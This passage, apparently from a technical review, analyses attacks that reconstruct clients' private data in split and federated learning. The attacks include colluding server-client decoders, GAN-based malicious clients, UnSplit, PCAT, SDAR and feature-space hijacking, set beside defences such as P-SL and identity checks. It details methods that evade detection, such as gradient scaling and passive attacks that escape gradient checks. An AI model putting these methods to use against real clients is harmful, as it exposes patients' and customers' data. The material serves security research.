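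Nearly all of this evidence is visual. Titcombe and colleagues print one reconstruction for each digit, so the exception for 4 and 8 is based on two images. They do not give a PSNR or SSIM for any reconstruction. They say in the main text that they will compare original and reconstructed images using distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of values depend on each other. But the table in their appendix gives the distance correlation between the inputs x and the intermediate outputs v, which does not measure how well the decoder reconstructed the images.

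They also acknowledge that MNIST images are relatively easy to reconstruct because they are small, simple and greyscale, and they expect more complex data to be harder. The accomplice's digits also came from the same collection as the victim's, whereas two hospitals may have different scanners and patients. However, the decoders worked without any tuning after ten passes through the data, and a dedicated attacker could probably improve on them. The experiment shows that the attack can work with a modest amount of data, but it provides no basis for estimating how many scans a colluding server and client would need to reconstruct another scan.

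### Whether a colluding attack is black-box

The colluding client has the client model's weights on its own computer, but the attack does not use them. Titcombe and colleagues' label "black-box" therefore describes only the method, since the attackers could use the weights if they chose.

In *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing To Enhance Client-side Data Privacy*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2022) use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" for almost the same attack. They call the setting white-box if a malicious client trains the decoder with its own copy of the client model, and black-box if the server obtains the training pairs by querying that client. In both cases the attacker trains a decoder on matched pairs of inputs and outputs. Given the same pairs and the same decoder, the reconstructions would be identical.

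A pair that has the weights could also run the white-box search of He and colleagues, or start that search from the decoder's reconstruction. The search would then adjust this plausible image to bring its output closer to the victim's v. Titcombe and colleagues did not try this, so their reconstructions are a lower bound on what a colluding pair can achieve.

They did use some inside knowledge to give the decoder a size and architecture similar to the classifier's, reasoning that the attackers have access to the model and would choose a suitable design. The attack would not count as black-box under Zhou and colleagues' stricter definition. This knowledge probably helped only a little, since He and colleagues' decoder did well with an unrelated architecture.

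Because the attack is black-box, hiding the client model's weights would not stop it, though it would prevent the white-box search. If the organiser locked the model inside a sealed chip so that no client could read the weights, an accomplice could still put its own scans in and record the outputs, which is all the decoder needs.

### What each party contributes

The colluding client's most valuable contribution is a copy of the client model, f1, which the pair can run as often as they like. The operator of a commercial prediction service can count a customer's queries, charge for them, or refuse a suspicious series of them, and OpenMined's tutorial lists restricted querying among the possible protections. A client with its own copy of f1 can query it offline. Titcombe and colleagues add that the attackers are under no time pressure because they never have to interact with a live system that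 might expose them. They conclude that a shortage of data "impedes an attacker, but does not stop them".

The colluding client also has the right kind of data. A hospital that joined a network for reading chest scans already has its own scans, whereas an outside attacker might struggle to collect a few thousand.

The server contributes the victim's outputs. Pasquini and colleagues observe that a server in split learning can always tell which client sent an output, because the protocol does not allow the server to combine outputs from different clients. In federated learning, by contrast, clients can use secure aggregation, which shows the server only their combined updates. A server in split learning can therefore link a reconstructed image to a particular hospital, even if the image itself identifies nobody.

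The server may also have kept old outputs. Titcombe and colleagues warn that a successful attack would then expose past uses of the network, including those of a client that had contributed to only one round of training. The weights of f1 stay fixed once training is over, so a single decoder can invert everything clients send afterward. If Hospital B used the network in March and left in April, a server that found a colluding client in September could still reconstruct the March scans.

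Outputs from the training period are harder to use because the client model changes from round to round. Titcombe and colleagues caution that a decoder may not work on outputs from early rounds. They tested only outputs from a finished model, so it is unknown how far back an attack could reach. An accomplice could improve its chances by saving old versions of f1. In the sequential form of split learning that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the clients take turns, and each passes its updated client model to the next. An accomplice would therefore receive a new copy each turn and could train a separate decoder for each copy.

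A client has no practical way to check that the server has deleted old outputs. Abramson, Hall and colleagues (2020) write in *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that, in ordinary data sharing, it is almost impossible to ensure that the recipient uses the data only for the original purpose. Split networks are meant to avoid this problem by keeping the data with the client, but it returns if a later accomplice can make v readable.

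### Assuming collusion away

Most research on split networks does not consider this attack. Pham and colleagues note that the literature usually treats the server as curious and assumes that the clients trust one another. They believed they were the first to consider both honest-but-curious clients and an honest-but-curious server in split learning, although Titcombe and colleagues had published a threat model with both the year before. Newer work on language models also excludes collusion. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026), for example, assumes a server that follows the protocol and "does not collude with external parties".

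In their review, Shabbir and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on adversaries that passively follow the protocol. They count collusion among the threats that exceed this assumption and can make many defences ineffective, and they call for tests against a range of attackers, up to malicious parties that collude. Collusion can be less aggressive than this grouping suggests. The server and client in Titcombe and colleagues' threat model run every computation correctly. They break only the assumption that each party keeps what it learns to itself, and no message in the protocol would reveal this.

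### Identity checks and their limit

Identity checks are one way to make collusion less likely. Titcombe and colleagues recommend them for anyone who wants to join as a client, so that the server cannot join under a false name. They cite two proposals for how to run the checks.

In the prototype by Abramson and colleagues, an NHS authority gives each hospital a digital credential showing that it is a real hospital, and a regulator gives another to the researcher who coordinates the training. Before exchanging anything else, the hospital and the researcher each check that a recognised authority signed the other's credential, issued it to the party presenting it, and has not withdrawn it. Abramson and colleagues built the system for federated learning, but the checks do not depend on how the parties divide the network.

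A server that invents a hospital to obtain f1 would fail this check, because no health authority would have issued the credential. The check does not prevent theft of the client model from a real hospital, and a hospital that hands over its copy under pressure would still pass because its credential is valid. Later users of the finished network also receive copies, so the organiser would have to check them as strictly as the original participants.

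The check is weakest against a genuine client that decides to help the server. A credential can prove that Hospital A is a hospital, but not what Hospital A will do with its copy of the client model. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that privacy-preserving methods succeed only if all parties take part "in earnest", and that a participant in basic federated learning can store a copy of the model. *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning* (Papadopoulos, Abramson and colleagues, 2021), which presents a later version of the system, describes trust as a calculation of risk that participants can limit but not eliminate.

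Abramson and colleagues also describe a case in which both parties knew who they were dealing with. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Trust gave patient records to the AI company DeepMind for an application to detect kidney failure early, under a contract that set out how DeepMind could use them. Critics later called the contract vague, and the Information Commissioner's Office found the arrangement illegal. The case did not involve a split network or any attempt to reconstruct data, but it shows that verifying a party's identity gives little assurance about how that party will use what it receives.

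Withdrawing a credential after an attack would help only a little. The authority could keep Hospital A out of future rounds, but Hospital A would still have its copy of f1, and the server would still have its record of what Hospital B sent. Retraining the client model would make the existing decoder less useful for new outputs, but the old outputs would remain exposed. Credentials may still discourage a hospital that fears being named, but someone would have to discover the collusion, and the attack leaves the victim no sign of it.

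Titcombe and colleagues also suggest not telling the server what the network is for, if it does not need to know. This would make it harder for a server acting alone to choose suitable training images, although their EMNIST result suggests that a rough guess may be enough. The precaution fails completely against collusion, because the colluding client knows what the network is for and can tell the server.

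Identity checks control who takes part but do not change what v reveals. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (2021) similarly argues that in federated learning, keeping data with its owners preserves control over the data but does not protect privacy without additional technical protection.

### A malicious client with an honest server

A client acting alone can also attack other clients, without seeing anything they send. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this by adapting an earlier attack on federated learning. In their experiment, the server was honest and the attacker was one of the clients training the network. They used the U-shaped variant of split learning and had each client calculate the error itself, so its data labels stayed private.

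The attacker picks a target class that other clients have examples of, such as the digit 3. It then trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker passes a generated image through the client's first layers, sends the result to the server as though it came from real data, and runs the server's reply through the last layers to get the probability that the image is a 3. It follows the gradient of this probability back to the generator and adjusts the generator to raise the probability. After many rounds, the generator produces images that the shared network classifies as 3s.

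The attacker needs the server's part of the network to stay fixed while the generator learns from it, but the server updates its weights whenever it receives a gradient. Pasquini and colleagues therefore have the client multiply its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it, so that the server's weights barely change. This shrinks the gradient that the server passes back by the same factor, so the client multiplies it by 100,000 to recover the signal that the generator needs. The server could check for unusually small gradients, but images that the network already classifies with confidence also produce small gradients.

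In alternate rounds, the attacker poisons the training. It labels the generated images as a different class and trains the shared network on them in the normal way. The network then has to learn to tell the other clients' real 3s from the imitations, and the generator can use what the network has learned to make better imitations in the next round.

They ran the attack for 10,000 rounds with ten honest clients and one attacker, on MNIST and the AT&T face dataset. The attacker did not know how the other clients' data were distributed. For each dataset, they show random images from generators aimed at three different classes, and conclude that the generators reproduced members of the target class. Like Titcombe and colleagues, they present only images as evidence and do not measure how closely these match the originals.

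The generator's images are what Pasquini and colleagues call prototypical examples. They show what the network classifies as a 3, not which 3s a particular client holds. The malicious client never receives another client's output, so it cannot link an image to a particular input or owner. The colluding pair can reconstruct a scan from a single Hospital B output, even if the scan was made long after training ended, whereas the malicious client can attack only during training.

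The colluding pair is passive, while the malicious client actively sends false data, mislabels images and alters gradients, which may damage the shared network. Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning, that passive attacks are harder to detect than active ones but give the attacker less control.

How much a prototypical example reveals depends on what each class represents. In the AT&T photographs, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class looks like that person, much like the faces that Fredrikson and colleagues recovered. In a network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", each class covers many patients, and a typical tumour scan need not resemble any one patient's scan.

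## Clients that share the same weights

A decoder built on Hospital A's client model works on Hospital B's outputs because both hospitals run the same weights. Pham and colleagues measured how much a colluding client can reconstruct when all clients share weights, then proposed a way to train the network in which no client receives another client's weights.

Titcombe and colleagues tested the attack only with a colluding client that had the victim's exact client model, so their results don't show how separate weights would affect the attack.

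### How clients come to hold the same model

In *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti, 2023), clients take turns training. A client requests the current weights of f1 from the client that trained last, replaces its own weights with them, and then trains with the server on its own data.

During training, the copies are not quite identical. When Hospital C finishes its turn, Hospital A still has the version it passed on earlier. But the updates usually shrink as training converges, so late in training an old copy differs little from a new one. After training, the organiser can give everyone the final version.

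Taking turns is slow, because only one client can train at a time. SplitFed, a combination of split and federated learning, lets the clients train in parallel. Each has its own copy of f1 and updates it on its own data. An aggregating server then averages the copies, usually giving more weight to clients with more data:

u = Σ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

Here uₖ is client k's weights, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total number of examples across all clients. If two hospitals have equal amounts of data, and training has changed a weight to 2.2 at one and 1.8 at the other, both start the next round with the average, 2.0. Their models are identical just after each averaging step, then diverge as local training resumes.

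Either method gives a colluding client the same weights as the other clients. *ResSFL* (2022), a defence paper on SplitFed, assumes an attacker that trains a decoder for the client model at a given stage of training, then applies it to the output of any client at that stage.

### Two scenarios with the same two parties

The curious client trains the decoder in the scenario that Pham and colleagues call white-box, and the curious server trains it in the one they call black-box.

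The labels reflect what the party training the decoder knows. The client has every weight of f1 on its own machine, but the server sees only the replies to its queries. The decoder does not use the weights in either scenario, so both are black-box in the sense used here.

The two scenarios differ in what the parties must reveal to each other. A client that trains the decoder needs the victim's outputs but can keep its own scans and weights private. A client that only answers queries can also keep both private, but the server must then find suitable images elsewhere. Whichever party trains the decoder is the first to see the victim's scans. The victim is equally exposed in both cases.

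### Training with separate weights

The proposed alternative, P-SL (privacy-enhanced split learning), leaves out the step in which a client requests the last client's weights. Each client keeps its own client model throughout, and all of them train against one server model. When Hospital B's turn comes, it resumes with the weights it had at the end of its previous turn. Only f2 carries over from one hospital to the next. The prediction for an input x at client k is then

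f2(f1⁽ᵏ⁾(x))

where f1⁽ᵏ⁾ is a client model that only client k has.

Pham and colleagues report that P-SL's accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary split learning under various distributions of data among the clients. One would expect it to be lower, because a hospital with few scans no longer benefits from a client model trained on the other hospitals' scans, and the server model has to process outputs from several different client models. P-SL also needs less communication, since the clients no longer send each other weights.

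Adding a client late is harder in P-SL. With shared weights, the new client can simply load the latest copy. In P-SL it has to train its own client model, and as the server model adapts to the newcomer, it may become worse at processing the outputs of earlier clients, which researchers call forgetting. The 2023 paper gives an idea of the size of this effect in a related case, where five clients passed on their weights as usual but some added random noise to their outputs. When only one client added noise, the network classified that client's digits with 66.3% accuracy. When all five added the same noise, the average was 73.4%. The server model had apparently adapted to the majority and become worse at processing the one client's noisy outputs.

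To reduce forgetting in P-SL, Pham and colleagues have the server cache earlier clients' outputs and train on them again. This improves accuracy, but it also gives the server a legitimate reason to keep the past outputs it would need if it colluded with a client.

Separate weights would also change who could collude with the server after training. An organisation that only wanted to use the finished network could no longer download a common client model, because none would exist. If it borrowed Hospital B's model instead, Hospital B would again be sharing its weights with a stranger.

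### The claim that leakage falls by half

According to Pham and colleagues, P-SL reduces the leakage of client data by up to 50% compared with ordinary split learning. They measured this by training a decoder on one client's model and data, applying it to other clients' outputs, and scoring the reconstructions with SSIM, both with and without shared weights.

The figure is the largest reduction they found. It also depends on SSIM, which Sun and colleagues found to agree only weakly with human judgement, so a halved score does not mean the attacker learns half as much.

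The attack also works better when the colluding client has plenty of data, with the SSIM reaching 0.73 in that case. Such a client can train a better client model and then has more examples for the decoder. A hospital that joins a network can't choose which other participants might collude, so the score for the attacker with the most data is more relevant to its risk than an average over all participants.

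### Why the decoder still partly works

A decoder can still partly recover inputs when the clients have separate weights, as the two-number client model shows. Hospital A's client model is f1(a, b) = (2a + b, a + b), as before, and its decoder computes a = v₁ − v₂ and b = 2v₂ − v₁. Hospital B has trained separately and has slightly different weights, giving (2.2a + b, a + b). For the input (3, 1), B sends (7.6, 4), and A's decoder returns (3.6, 0.4). Both values are off by 0.6, but the reconstruction still shows that a is much larger than b.

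Now suppose B's model had learned the same two sums in the opposite order, (a + b, 2a + b). B would send (4, 7), and A's decoder would return (−3, 10), which is useless. Independently trained neural networks can easily differ in this way because the order of the numbers inside a network is arbitrary. If B had its own server model, the order would not affect B's predictions, because that server model would learn to use B's order.

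P-SL has only one server model, which has been trained on Hospital A's outputs with 2a + b in first place. If B sent the numbers in the other order, B's predictions would be poor, and the gradients from the server would push B's weights towards the order that f2 can use. The shared server model therefore keeps the clients' outputs in roughly the same format, even though the clients never exchange weights.

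Pham and colleagues explain the remaining leakage as a query-free attack. Hospital A's client model serves as a stand-in for B's, much like the one that He and colleagues trained by connecting it to the real server model. As with that stand-in, A's model can differ from B's in any part of v that the server model ignores, so separate weights can make reconstructions worse without preventing them.

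The similarity probably also depends on the clients' initial weights. If two hospitals start from the same published network and train briefly, their client models will be similar whether or not they exchange weights, so P-SL should protect them less than it would protect two hospitals that start from different random weights.

### An attacker that adapts to the victim

The attacker in these experiments did not adjust its decoder for the difference between its client model and the victim's, although the server holds many of the victim's outputs, which would help it do so. The 50% therefore measures protection against an attacker that makes no such adjustment.

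*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on what adapting would achieve. The server in that paper has no accomplice, but the simplest version of its attack resembles the one on P-SL. The server uses auxiliary data to train a stand-in client model against the real server model, and trains a decoder for the stand-in.

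This simple version failed in their hardest setting, where a 20-layer network classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and the client ran 15 of the layers. The stand-in eventually classified its own images about as well as the real client model classified the victim's, but the two models produced different outputs. The decoder could reconstruct the attacker's own photographs accurately, but not the victim's. The client models were not interchangeable even though both classified well through the same server model, which fits the partial protection that Pham and colleagues found.

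The improved attack adds a second network, a discriminator, which learns to tell the victim's real outputs from the stand-in's. The attacker then trains the stand-in, s, on its labelled images (x, y) to reduce

classification error of f2(s(x)) − λ · log d(s(x))

where d is the probability the discriminator gives to an output having come from the victim, and λ sets how much fooling it counts. The stand-in now has to produce outputs that look like the victim's as well as outputs that lead to the right class. A further discriminator pushes the decoder to turn the victim's outputs into realistic images.

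Zhu and colleagues switched these parts off in turn:

| Discriminators in use | Mean squared error | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0607 | 25% |
| Only the one for realistic images | 0.0579 | 24% |
| Only the one that matches the victim's outputs | 0.0234 | 15% |
| Both | 0.0212 | 15% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from matching the stand-in's outputs to the victim's. Requiring realistic images did little on its own. *LightSplit* (2026) still describes the full attack, SDAR, as the state of the art among passive attacks on split learning.

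A colluding pair could adapt in the same way by copying the accomplice's client model, training the copy further until the discriminator could no longer distinguish its outputs from the victim's, and then training a decoder for the adjusted copy. The pair would have a better starting point than Zhu and colleagues' server, because the accomplice's model helped shape f2 during the real training.

The comparison in the table supports only the conclusion that a fixed decoder can seriously understate what an attacker could recover from a client with different weights. It is not a result for P-SL, because Zhu and colleagues did not attack P-SL, and their network, split point and score all differ from those behind the 50%.

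Matching outputs also has a weakness: the discriminator cannot distinguish a difference in weights from a difference in patients. If Hospital B's inputs have larger values of a than Hospital A's, B's first output will tend to be larger, as it would if B's weight were 2.2 instead of 2. An attacker who mistakes one for the other will adjust the stand-in the wrong way.

Zhu and colleagues gave clients different data by dividing the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, among them. The mean squared error was 0.0300 with one client, 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten, so a typical pixel error grew from about 17% to 20%. They suggest that the server could counter this by collecting separate auxiliary data for each client. The test did not vary whether clients shared weights, so it does not isolate the effect of P-SL's change.

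The server and the colluding client might also be able to match a few of the victim's inputs to their outputs. For example, if Hospital A had transferred a patient to Hospital B along with the patient's scan, and the attackers could tell which of B's outputs came from that scan, they would have a true input-output pair for B's client model. A few such pairs would not be enough to train a new decoder, but they could help correct one that already partly works.

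*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a more recent example of reuse, an attack that reconstructs a text from its embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the network that produces it is called an encoder. The attack first produces a rough reconstruction, then passes it to a correction model. The attacker can train the correction model entirely on a local encoder and use it against a different encoder without retraining.

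The correction model transfers because it takes in text instead of embeddings. It learns to repair the kinds of mistakes that the earlier stages make, so it doesn't depend on the order and scale of the numbers inside the target encoder. P-SL's attacker had to transfer the decoder, which takes those numbers as input and is therefore more sensitive to changes in the client model. A colluding server and client could conceivably train a similar model to correct the images from a mismatched decoder, but this would only help if the first reconstruction retained something of the victim's scan.

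### Clients with different kinds of data

The clients so far have held the same kind of data about different people, but in vertical federated learning they hold different data about the same people. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online retailer that develop a credit-scoring model together. The bank's client model might take income and debts as input, while the retailer's takes purchases. Each client sends its model's output to the server, which combines the two.

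In this arrangement the accomplice's client model cannot be the same as the victim's, because the two accept different inputs and have different weights. A decoder trained on the bank's f1 would turn any output into an income and a debt, so it would produce meaningless numbers from the retailer's outputs, if it could accept them at all. In *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) accordingly regard attacks that assume access to the client's weights as better suited to the horizontal case, where clients share a model, than to the vertical one.

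They also prove that, without any prior knowledge of the data, a server cannot reconstruct the inputs to a client model that consists of one linear layer. Let the rows of X be the client's inputs and W its weights, so that it sends XW. Now take any orthogonal matrix U, which rotates or reflects the data without changing distances and satisfies UUᵀ = I. A client with the data XU and the weights UᵀW would send exactly the same numbers:

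(XU)(UᵀW) = XW

This remains true during training because the gradient for the rotated client's weights is Uᵀ times the gradient for the original's, so ordinary gradient descent keeps the two sets of weights related by Uᵀ. The server receives identical outputs from both clients and cannot tell them apart. In the two-number example, a client that swapped both its inputs and the corresponding weights would still send (7, 4), but its input would be (1, 3) instead of (3, 1).

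A colluding client with the same weights would remove this ambiguity because it has inputs matched to their outputs. Knowing what the data look like can also remove it. For example, an attacker who has seen scans can reject a rotated mixture of pixels because it does not resemble a scan. A wrong answer may be harder to recognise in a table of incomes and purchases.

A colluding bank could still help the server in other ways. It knows which customers the two companies share, and it may be able to make reasonable guesses about their spending from what it knows about their income. It could also have some of the retailer's data from another source, which would give the server inputs to match with the retailer's outputs. This help is much less useful than a working copy of the retailer's client model, and the server would have to build an imitation of that model itself.

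Clients can also hold different parts of one network. In *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026), one client supplies the data and runs the first part, while other clients earn rewards for training later parts. Under the threat model, all of these clients are honest-but-curious, and the training clients do not collude unless stated otherwise. Two colluding training clients would still lack a copy of the first part, because only the client with the data has it.

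## A server with no accomplice

Without a colluding client, a server in split learning still has the victim's outputs, its own model f2 and, in the standard arrangement, the label of every training image. It lacks matched pairs of images and outputs, so it cannot train a decoder as it could with a colluding client. It can instead search for the client model's weights, train an imitation of the client model, or tamper with training to make the client model easy to invert.

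### Guessing the weights and the input together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, assume a server that has no images and knows only the architecture of the client model. The server begins with random weights w and a placeholder image x, and looks for a combination that reproduces the victim's output v:

‖f1(w, x) − v‖² + λ · TV(x)

He and colleagues' white-box search reduces this same quantity, but here the weights are unknown too. Adjusting the image and the weights at once often gave poor results, so the server alternates between improving the image with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the image fixed.

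Many wrong combinations of input and client model fit the victim's output, and the server cannot tell by searching which combination is right. In the two-number example, the victim sent (7, 4). The input (3, 1) with the weights of (2a + b, a + b) produces this output, but so does the input (7, 4) with a client model that passes its input through unchanged.

Knowing the architecture rules out some wrong answers, because a convolutional layer has to apply the same few weights at every position. It probably helps less as the client runs more layers, because the search has more weights to adjust. In the networks that Zhu and colleagues attacked, the client model had 29,424 weights at the shallowest split and 124,912 at the deepest, while each picture contained only 3,072 numbers.

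Erdoğan and colleagues tested six split points and also measured the network's accuracy when the guessed weights replaced the real client model in front of f2. On MNIST, where the original network was 98% accurate, this copy reached 97.45% at the shallowest split and 63.3% at the deepest. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 58.03% to 18.54%, compared with 71% for the original and 10% for random guessing. The reconstruction error on MNIST roughly doubled between the shallowest and deepest splits, from 0.048 to 0.098, although it did not rise at every step.

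### Training an imitation alongside the client

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, train a stand-in client model through f2, as He and colleagues did in their query-free attack. PCAT, short for pseudo-client attack, does this during split learning, against each successive version of f2, instead of waiting until training has finished. One round works as follows:

1. The victim sends its outputs and their labels.
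2. The server picks images of its own with the same labels, passes them through the stand-in and then f2, and calculates the classification error.
3. The server uses this error to update only the stand-in.
4. The server updates f2 and returns gradients to the client, using only the victim's data.

The client receives the same gradients that an honest server would send, so it has nothing to detect.

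To test whether the successive versions of f2 matter, Gao and Zhang gave the server ten MNIST images, one of each digit. A complete network trained on those ten images classified 51.33% of test digits correctly. A stand-in trained against the finished f2 reached 83.05%, and one trained against the successive versions reached 90.7%. The successive versions plausibly help because the stand-in adapts to the same changes in f2, in the same order, as the real client model, and so develops like it. The earliest versions are too erratic to be useful, and skipping the first 100 batches in a similar test raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%.

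Once the stand-in is ready, the server runs its own images through it and trains a decoder to recover them from the outputs. Because the server has so few examples, the decoder's reconstructions of the victim's images are rough. The server refines each reconstruction until the stand-in's output for it is close to v. This is the same search as in the white-box attack, except that it uses the stand-in instead of f1 and starts from the decoder's reconstruction.

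Gao and Zhang estimate that the server needs a dataset about 0.1% to 5% the size of the private training set. With ten Tiny ImageNet images per class, the stand-in and f2 together reached 73.46% accuracy, while a network trained on those images alone reached 13.62%. On MNIST, the server could reconstruct the victim's 3s without having any 3s of its own.

The experiments may make the attack look stronger than it is. Most of the figures measure classification rather than reconstruction, and in many of the tests the server's images came from the victim's own training set. When Gao and Zhang tried other images, the stand-in became less accurate as the images grew less like the victim's.

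### Making the stand-in's outputs match

The simple attack that failed in Zhu and colleagues' hardest setting closely resembled PCAT. Their improved attack, SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization), adds the two discriminators that gave it its advantage in the earlier comparison. They call the stand-in a "simulator."

The server trains four networks of its own. In the formulas below, x is one of the server's images, y is its label and v is an output from the victim. Each discriminator returns a probability.

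| Network | What it does | What training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in, s | Imitates the client model | classification error of f2(s(x)) against y − λ · log d(s(x)) |
| Output discriminator, d | Tells the victim's outputs from the stand-in's | −log d(v) − log(1 − d(s(x))) |
| Decoder, g | Turns outputs back into images | mean squared error of g(s(x)) against x − μ · log e(g(v)) |
| Image discriminator, e | Tells the server's real images from reconstructions | −log e(x) − log(1 − e(g(v))) |

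The server updates all four in every round while holding f2 fixed. The decoder's loss contains both s(x) and v. The server knows the right answer for s(x) and can measure the error directly, but without one for v, it can only push the decoder to return something that looks like a real image.

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.02 and μ to 0.00001. If d gives a stand-in output a 10% chance of being real, the penalty is 0.02 × 2.30, or about 0.046. This is small compared with the classification errors early in training. Once the stand-in classifies an image with 99% confidence, its classification error is only 0.01, and the penalty makes up most of the remaining loss. The stand-in therefore keeps changing after it has learned to classify, whereas in the simple attack it had little error left to reduce by that point.

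In the earlier two-number example, the stand-in computes (a + 2b, a + b) instead of (2a + b, a + b), and f2's output cannot reveal the mistake because f2 uses only the second number. But if inputs like (3, 1) are common and inputs like (1, 3) are rare, the victim will mostly send outputs like (7, 4), while the stand-in will mostly produce outputs like (5, 4). The discriminator can learn this difference and push the stand-in towards the right weights.

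If (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally common, however, both models produce (7, 4) and (5, 4) equally often. The discriminator then cannot distinguish their outputs, and the decoder may return (1, 3) when the victim's input was (3, 1). Matching the overall distribution of outputs does not guarantee that the decoder will recover the right input from each one.

### The attacks on one pixel scale

Mean squared errors from different papers are comparable only if the pixels have the same range. Zhu and colleagues scale pixels from 0 to 1. With a range of −1 to 1, the same visible mistake would produce an error four times as large. Erdoğan and colleagues do not state a range, so their errors cannot safely be compared with those for SDAR.

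Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by running all three attacks on the same networks and images. They gave PCAT and SDAR the same auxiliary data and the same stand-in architecture. These are the mean squared errors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier:

| Split level | Layers the client runs | UnSplit | PCAT | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.0667 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 |
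| 5 | 11 | 0.0673 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.0679 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.0663 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 |

CIFAR-10 pixels on this scale have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a plain grey picture would score about 0.06. UnSplit did no better at any level, and PCAT did only slightly better at level 7. A grey picture would have a PSNR of about 12 dB, above the 10 dB that He and colleagues counted as good for digits, so that threshold is useless for these photographs.

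SDAR's typical pixel error was about 9% of the brightness range at level 4 and 15% at level 7. Zhu and colleagues describe the reconstructions at level 4 as nearly perfect and those at level 7 as visibly good. They did not ask people to identify what the pictures showed.

Their main claim, an error below 0.025 at level 7, does not hold for every network. PlainNet-20 has the same layers as ResNet-20 but lacks the shortcut connections that carry information past some of them. SDAR's error on PlainNet-20 was 0.0350, or a typical pixel error of 19%.

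PCAT's results look much worse here than in Gao and Zhang's paper. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its description, because the original code was not public at the time. Gao and Zhang also attacked a wider CIFAR-10 network, with up to 512 filters in a layer compared with at most 64 in ResNet-20, and gave the client at most four convolutional layers. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the number of filters, SDAR generally reconstructed images more accurately, because a wider layer sends more numbers about each image. Narrowing the client's last layer may therefore add some privacy without giving the device more work.

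Giving the client more layers did not stop SDAR either. At level 9 the client runs every convolutional layer and the server is left with only 650 weights, which defeats the purpose of splitting the network. SDAR's error was still falling when training ended.

In U-shaped split learning, the server has neither the labels nor the last layers, so SDAR trains another stand-in for those layers on the server's own labelled images. To stop it from memorising those images, the server gives some of them random labels. At level 7 with ResNet-20, the reconstruction error rose only to 0.0247. SDAR also inferred 98.71% of the victim's CIFAR-10 labels, but only 37.19% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

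For the U-shaped tests, Zhu and colleagues tried several settings and kept the ones that performed best. They argue that a real server could do the same by rerunning the attack on stored outputs. But a real server doesn't have the original images, so it couldn't measure each setting's error and would have to judge by how plausible the reconstructed images looked.

### Data, labels and a guess at the architecture

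In its main experiments, SDAR had as many labelled images as the victim, none of them from the victim's set. An attacker would rarely have that many, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the auxiliary data in steps. The error on ResNet-20 rose from 0.0212 to 0.0248 with a tenth as many images as the victim, and to 0.0297 with a twentieth, a typical pixel error of 17%. The attack can thus work with an amount of data at about the upper end of PCAT's range.

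The content of the images matters more. When Zhu and colleagues removed ten of the 100 classes from the server's CIFAR-100 images, the error on ResNet-20 rose from 0.0220 to 0.0329. The server also cannot use images from classes that f2 doesn't recognise, because it would have no correct answer to check the stand-in against. A server attacking a hospital would need scans labelled with the same diagnoses that the network predicts, which are harder to find than scans alone.

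The architecture was less important. When Zhu and colleagues gave the server a plain convolutional stand-in for a ResNet-20 client model, the error at level 7 rose to 0.0258. Gao and Zhang found that guessing a network that is too small is worse than guessing one that is too large. On MNIST, the stand-in and f2 reached 97.17% accuracy with the right architecture, 97.13% with a more complex one and only 73.60% with a simpler one.

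*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes an attack, FORA, that needs no labels and does not use f2. The server trains the stand-in only to produce outputs that resemble the victim's. One part of the loss comes from a discriminator, as in SDAR. The other part passes both sets of outputs through several functions and compares the averages, so the stand-in has to match the spread and shape of the victim's outputs as well as their centre. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the stand-in and applies it to the victim's outputs from the final round.

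The server's images came from different collections than the victim's. For CIFAR-10 photographs, FORA used 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a similar collection, and reached a PSNR of 22.19 dB at the second of four split points. PCAT reached 17.29 dB there, even though it had 5% of the victim's own images. FORA failed at the deepest split point, with a PSNR of 10.45 dB and an SSIM of 0.030, both slightly below PCAT's. This is possibly because too many stand-ins can match the general pattern of the outputs at that depth, and FORA has no classification task to narrow them down.

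The source of the images mattered more for faces than for CIFAR-10. At the second split point, FORA scored 17.11 dB with faces from another collection and 21.55 dB with faces from the victim's collection. The same change raised the CIFAR-10 score by only 0.6 dB. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face collections differ in how their makers select and align the photographs. A hospital's scans may well behave more like the faces, since they also follow one layout that depends on the equipment.

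### Steering the client model

A server that breaks the protocol can avoid imitation. In the feature-space hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues, the server first trains an encoder and a matching decoder on public images. It then replaces the true gradients with ones that push the client model's outputs towards the encoder's. Once the outputs are close enough, the server can use the decoder to reconstruct the client's inputs from them.

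On CIFAR-10 at level 7, Zhu and colleagues found that hijacking produced only slightly better reconstructions than SDAR. It also slowed the training of the network the client had asked for, which a client might notice. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that an automatic check on the returned gradients detected the hijacking and stopped the training, leaving the server with poor reconstructions. SDAR, PCAT and FORA do not alter the gradients, so such a check would not detect them.

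### What a copy of the client model would add

| Attacker | Images it needs | Labels | What it knows of the client model | When it prepares the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server using UnSplit | None | No | The exact architecture | Whenever it has the victim's outputs |
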